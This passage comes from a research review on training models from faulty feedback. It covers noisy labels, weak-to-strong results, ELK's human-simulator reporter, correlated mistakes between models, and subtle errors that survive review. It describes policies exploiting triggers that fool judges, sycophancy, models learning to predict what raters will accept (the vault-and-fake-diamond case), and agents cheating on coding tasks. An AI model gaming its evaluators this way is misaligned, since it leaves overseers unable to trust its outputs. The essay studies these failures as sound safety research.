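Zhu and Kang gave this second correction the true error rates and tested it on answer keys that contained the model's own mistakes. They also tested four other modified training methods. With half the keys wrong, none of the five consistently improved on ordinary training, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. The correction also failed on human mistakes in database queries, where models trained with it were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than those trained on corrected data.

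This is probably because the correction treats every question alike. Training would have to reverse the reward on the questions with wrong answer keys, but the dataset's average error rate doesn't show which ones those are.

Neither correction has been tested on exploitable errors, which are false positives that a policy can learn to cause. Developers can instead train a judge to reject known triggers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the judge's average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But a new search found other triggers that fooled the improved judges 9–31% of the time.

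### Telling the model how good its feedback is

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) keep the faulty feedback but describe its faults to the model. During training, every prompt includes a description of the evaluator, such as how easily a user's claims sway the evaluator. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training. They hope the model learns how its answers should change with the quality of the evaluation and applies that pattern to the better evaluator.

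In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer political questions from examples written with a progressive or conservative slant. When the training prompts described the slant and the test prompts requested an unbiased answer, 64.8% of the answers were even-handed. The figure was 49.8% without the descriptions and 49.4% with randomly shuffled ones, so the descriptions had to be accurate to help. However, the original model scored 82.0% before this training, although it also refused to answer more often. Related Claude models wrote the training examples and graded the results, which may have affected the scores.

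The second experiment trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. The value of s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training, and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. For the test, the prompt described an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. The model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

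Six of the nine training runs behind that average learned to use the description, while the other three stayed sycophantic. The test was also fairly easy, because correcting the user already earned a higher reward than agreeing whenever s was below 1. The model had therefore practised with evaluators who rewarded honesty, and only had to extrapolate slightly beyond them. Learning from evaluators who all rewarded the same mistake would be harder.

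A related method, inoculation prompting, adds text to the training prompt that justifies the unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with that text instead of with ordinary use. Harris and colleagues did not compare the two methods. Both require developers to identify and describe a fault in the feedback, so neither can target a misconception nobody has noticed.

### A few careful labels or many ordinary ones?

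Most of these methods need some careful labels, and developers could instead spend the money on a larger number of ordinary ones. Suppose an ordinary label costs $1 and an expert label, which is always right, costs $10. If ordinary annotators make independent random errors 20% of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong 5.8% of the time and costs half as much as the expert. But on false claims that quote an exact percentage, each annotator is wrong 60% of the time, so buying more ordinary labels makes the majority vote worse, and a vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

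Expert labels are therefore most valuable where ordinary annotators are likely to share a mistake. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained on its own most common answers until its accuracy collapsed. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a method that sends experts the items on which an AI labeller is least certain. The method guarantees, with high probability, that no more than a chosen share of the dataset is mislabelled. Developers need more expert labels to meet this guarantee when the AI is confident in its wrong labels. The method also counts the experts' own mistakes as correct.

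Careful checking can help even with a small dataset. Zhu and Kang saw gains from correcting 600 database questions, which took at least 1,200 reviews because a second person checked the first reviewer's work. They did not test what the same effort would have achieved if spent on more uncorrected questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much uncorrected data would match the gains from correction. Gupta and Joshi mention a much cheaper repair, an automated procedure that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

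More computing power doesn't seem to be a good substitute for accurate verdicts. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that small models trained with artificial verifier errors lost accuracy, and that letting them write more answers per question did not close the gap.

### Which errors each method handles

Gupta and Joshi found no method for handling faulty verifiers that researchers had shown to work on random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The table uses the same three categories for the methods above. Exploitable errors are also systematic, but have their own column.

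| Method | Random errors | Systematic errors | Exploitable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative label refinement | Should replace many of them | Leaves mistakes the supervisor believes | No test |
| Trust functions | No separate test | Remove many of a weak model's mistakes, but not those in the "known" answers | No test |
| Annotator reliability estimates | Suited to careless individuals | Fail if most annotators share the mistake | No test |
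| Models of evaluators' beliefs | Not designed for these | Work in theory if the beliefs are known | Work in theory for hidden failures |
| Corrections for known error rates | Raise accuracy | Help with rejected formats, fail on wrong answer keys | No test |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | No test | Reduced a known political slant | Reduced sycophancy in six of nine runs |
| Training a judge to reject known triggers | Not designed for this | Covers only the known triggers | Prevented collapse, but new triggers still worked |
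| Expert labels or a trusted verifier | Work, but repeated ordinary labels may be cheaper | Work on the items they cover | Prevented collapse when used at every second training step |

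## Will more capable models copy human mistakes more or less?

None of these methods reliably removes a mistake that most supervisors share. Developers would need these methods less if more capable models didn't copy such mistakes. In 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger student models repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is encouraging. But those supervisors were small language models, and people may be much easier for a large model to imitate than small models are.

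### Why a capable model might ignore its raters' mistakes

A model that can write complicated code can probably also tell whether the code does what the user asked. Burns and colleagues argue that the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of such a model's existing abilities to use, not teach it the task. Labels can do this even if many of them are wrong.

Simplicity may also help models avoid copying mistakes. Suppose raters reward accurate answers but tend to accept false ones that quote an exact percentage. The rule "accept accurate answers" fits their labels fairly well. Adding an exception for false answers with exact percentages fits slightly better, but makes the rule more complex. Harris and colleagues cite experiments in which neural networks learned simpler functions earlier in training. They suggest that a pretrained model with a good grasp of the intended task might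 correct its raters' errors just by learning a simple rule that roughly fits their labels. A more capable model should start with a clearer concept of accuracy, which would make the intended rule even easier to learn.

There is also some evidence that models have information their answers don't reflect. Harris and colleagues list studies in which models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and in which a model's internal activations indicated that a statement was false even though the text was misleading. So a model that repeats a rater's mistake may already have the information it needs to avoid it.

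Harris and colleagues don't expect simplicity to remove every mistake. It protects against complicated exceptions but not simple ones. For example, "agree with the user" is a very short rule, and it explains many of raters' choices if they often reward agreement.

### A model that predicts the rater

A model can also work out the right answer and still learn to give the one a person would expect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some form have worked out that the diamond will be gone.

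The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using the AI's internal state. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- A direct translator finds the part of the AI's internal state that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms.
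- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when the thief leaves a convincing fake. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. The human simulator has learned to predict the label because its training rewarded that, so it can give the wrong answer without any intent to deceive.

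With perfect labels, the two reporters fit the training data equally well. If people make predictable mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it predicts the mistaken labels as well as the correct ones. Random mistakes favour neither reporter, since neither can predict them.

If more capable models represent the world in less familiar ways, simplicity could end up favouring the human simulator over the direct translator. A human simulator has to include a whole model of how people reason, but direct translation gets harder as the AI's way of representing the world moves further from ours. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that represents a room as particles or fields. Working out from those whether the room contains a diamond could be more complex than imitating a person who looks at the video.

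Several attempts to penalise the human simulator fail for similar reasons. A follow-up, *ELK prize results*, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to changes in the AI's internal state. A human simulator could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

Christiano and colleagues offer these as counterexamples rather than forecasts, since they reject a method if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. They are also more hopeful about mistaken labels than about the problem that remains when every label is right. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, or train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong. They could also find the few labels that most affect the reporter and check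 those again. But the labels would need to be extremely accurate. If training takes 10,000 labels, the error rate should be well below one in 10,000, and if it takes a billion, it may have to be near one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about AI risk, expects the problem to return with sufficiently powerful AI, because the best predictor of the labels will always take into account the person who gave them.

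### How the amount of data changes the answer

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because each can be right for a different amount of data. We can see this by counting the bits of information a model needs to account for its labels. A more complicated rule takes more bits, and each label the rule gets wrong adds more. A label that the rule gives a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits.

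Suppose 1% of the labels contain predictable human mistakes, and a model needs 5,000 extra bits to describe how people make them. With 10,000 labels, an accurate model contradicts 100 of them, and encoding those exceptions takes 1,000 bits. That is fewer than 5,000, so the simplest account of the labels is the truth plus some unexplained errors. With a million labels, there are 10,000 exceptions, and encoding them takes 100,000 bits, far more than describing how the raters make mistakes.

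Now suppose that pretraining has already taught the model how people think, so that it needs only 200 more bits to apply this knowledge to the raters. Copying then takes fewer bits than the alternative, even with 10,000 labels. A more capable model knows more about both the task and people, and these two kinds of knowledge have opposite effects on how much it copies.

Real training doesn't search for the shortest description, and developers can stop it long before the model fits every label. That favours the hopeful case, provided the model learns the task before it learns the mistakes. The numbers above are invented, and nobody knows how many bits a large language model would need to predict a particular group of raters. The example still illustrates why good results with a small dataset might not last when developers collect more labels or train for longer.

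### What experiments with noisy labels can show

Optimists about human feedback sometimes point out that image classifiers can learn from very bad labels. In work by Rolnick and colleagues, a classifier of handwritten digits still did well when each correct label came with twenty random ones. This is possible because the correct label is still the most common, even though most of the labels are wrong. Suppose images of a zero have ten correct labels and 200 random labels spread evenly over the ten digits. About 20 of the random labels will also be "0", so "0" appears about 30 times and each wrong digit about 20 times.

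The researchers also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits, which is closer to human error. Accuracy stayed fairly high as long as the correct label was the most common. When a wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%.

Optimists and pessimists both cite this result as support. Optimists take it to show that a model can avoid copying a regular, easily described mistake. Pessimists reply that the test counted only the classifier's top answer. If a fifth of the ones in the training data are labelled "7", the classifier could learn to give "7" a 20% probability, which is exactly the raters' mistake, and still score as correct because it ranks "1" first. This explanation is incomplete, because it predicts that accuracy will stay flat until the wrong label is as common as the right one, then collapse. Accuracy began to decline earlier,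 perhaps because noisy labels also leave the classifier with less useful data.

The pessimist has the stronger argument, but it doesn't establish much. The experiments cover mistakes that raters make less than half the time on any recognisable kind of image, so they provide little evidence about false claims with exact percentages, which the invented supervisor accepts 60% of the time. They also don't show how often real raters are wrong about most examples of some kind.

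The weak-to-strong results have led to a similar dispute. Suppose a supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the student agrees with 90% of its right answers and repeats 70% of its mistakes. These figures roughly match some of the 2023 results on yes/no tasks. The student is then wrong on 34% of all questions, made up of 6% where the supervisor was right and 28% where the supervisor was wrong. Copying appears to have caused 28 of those 34 percentage points.

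But as in the invented case, the student might have made some of those mistakes even after training on correct answers. A student about as large as its supervisor tends to make the same mistakes whatever labels it learns from, while a much larger one makes fewer mistakes regardless of the labels. Larger students may therefore have repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes partly because they could answer more of the questions correctly, and not only because they were less likely to learn mistakes from the labels.

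### Two ways the 2023 results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues name two important differences between their experiments and a situation where people supervise a model more capable than themselves. Both differences probably made the experimental results look better than they should.

Future models may find human mistakes easier to imitate than the students in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" found their supervisors' mistakes. The paper calls this issue imitation saliency. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it gets a great deal of practice at predicting what people think and say. The students had no comparable practice at predicting the small language models that supervised them. The researchers conjecture that if two students are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating the supervisor's labels will learn the task less well from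 a faulty supervisor. Consistent with this, in their tests with artificial errors, students that could easily match their supervisors hardly improved on them.

The other difference is pretraining leakage, meaning that the students' pretraining data probably included good answers to similar questions. Future models may be able to do things that no person has demonstrated, and supervisors may find it harder to draw out those abilities. The experiment with image models pretrained without labels partly addresses this concern, but only for ordinary photographs.

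Leakage could also protect a model from familiar human mistakes. The web contains many corrections of common misconceptions, so the model's training data may include an explanation of why its rater is wrong. This is some reason for optimism about mistakes that experts have already noticed, but not about undiscovered ones.

Developers could instead avoid faulty labels by training only on questions that people can answer reliably, as in the vault example. Burns and colleagues tried this by training models on correctly labeled easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles much harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on the rest, so the approach may work better in some subjects than in others.

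### Do models increasingly share each other's mistakes?

More and more often, the supervisor is itself a capable model, so it also matters whether capable models make the same mistakes as each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure of this. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure compares their agreement with what chance would produce:

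similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the invented case, the supervisor is right 80% of the time and the student 84%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 67.2% of claims and both wrong on 3.2%, so they would agree on 70.4%. They actually agree on 88%, which gives a similarity of (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) ≈ 0.59. The other student, equally accurate but repeating none of the supervisor's mistakes, agrees with the supervisor on 64% and scores −0.22. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer, and in multiple-choice tests it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

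The researchers tested 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and measured how similar their mistakes were. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. The cause is unclear, but overlapping training data is one plausible explanation.

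Weak-to-strong training seems to work less well when the supervisor and student make similar mistakes. Across 12 supervisor-student pairs and 15 tasks, students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. After the researchers controlled for this difference, the correlation was −0.35, which is still unlikely to be chance. They did not vary similarity on its own, so the link may not be causal.

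The same experiment gives a cleaner estimate of copying than overall agreement does. The researchers looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but that the student was able to answer, because it got them right when trained on correct answers. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the student got 71.9% of these questions right, so it repeated the supervisor's mistake on about 28%.

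Models also tend to judge similar models leniently. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. All nine judges favored models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer who replaces human raters with a capable model may therefore get fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be ones that the student would make anyway and that another model would miss.

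These comparisons are between models, so they don't show that models are becoming more like people. But the paper cites earlier work on image classifiers by Geirhos and colleagues, who found early signs that models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

### Mistakes that survive review

A model could copy fewer human mistakes and still become harder to supervise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI agents that do AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

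Suppose an agent's research contains 80 obvious mistakes, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. After review, 8 obvious and 18 subtle mistakes remain. The total has fallen from 100 to 26, but the share that are subtle has risen from 20% to 69%. If developers then train the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, it learns to avoid the mistakes they catch, but the training doesn't discourage the ones they miss. Training could even favour subtle mistakes that make a result look more convincing, as in the disputed experiment on misleading raters.

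Some of these mistakes may be unlike anything a person would do. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. Any reviewer would understand the problem once it was pointed out, but few would think to look for it. So an agent can end up making a mistake because the reviewer doesn't notice it, without inheriting a false belief from the reviewer.

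They also worry that mistakes in different pieces of research may have the same cause. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is one in ten. Agents that have the same parameters and training data are more likely than separate human teams to share such an assumption.

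Human research contains undetected mistakes too, and science usually corrects them over time. Bowkis and colleagues think that safety research can't count on this, because people might discover a mistake only after deploying a dangerous model. Their paper presents an argument, with no experiment to test it, and people can still catch most of the failures they cite in existing models, such as cheating on impossible coding tasks. Better tools could also help reviewers miss fewer mistakes. But the basic point about selection applies however capable the agent is, as long as reviewers miss some kinds of mistake more often than others.

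### Experiments that would separate the two views

The most direct test would train strong student models on real human mistakes while keeping the correct answers hidden from everyone involved in the training. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. Non-specialist adults could also supervise them on medical or legal questions that specialists have already answered.

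The researchers would need students of several sizes from one model family. They would train each on the human labels, on correct labels, and on labels with the same number of mistakes placed at random. Then, on new questions that the student can answer after training on correct labels, they would count how often it repeats the human mistake. If the hopeful view is right, that share should fall as students get larger, as it seemed to when the supervisors were small models. If people are easy for capable models to imitate, it should rise, especially with more labels. The experiment should include kinds of questions that most of the supervisors get wrong, because a student may copy those mistakes even if it filters out others well.

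A variation could test imitation saliency. Researchers would train one copy of a student model to predict the raters' answers on unrelated subjects, and give a second copy the same amount of practice at predicting different people. Both copies would then learn from the raters' faulty labels. If the first copy repeated more of the mistakes, its practice at predicting the raters would be part of the cause.

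Leakage is harder to rule out, because good answers to most questions are on the web. Bowkis and colleagues propose using research problems that people solved only after the model's training data ends. They also suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. That would show which mistakes reviewers miss.

A student might do well on all these tests and still be a poor source of rewards. Burns and colleagues therefore recommend training a policy against a reward model that has recovered most of the gap. If the policy's true quality kept rising along with its reward, the remaining mistakes would be mostly harmless. If quality fell while the reward rose, the policy would have found mistakes that had seemed unimportant from the accuracy figures.
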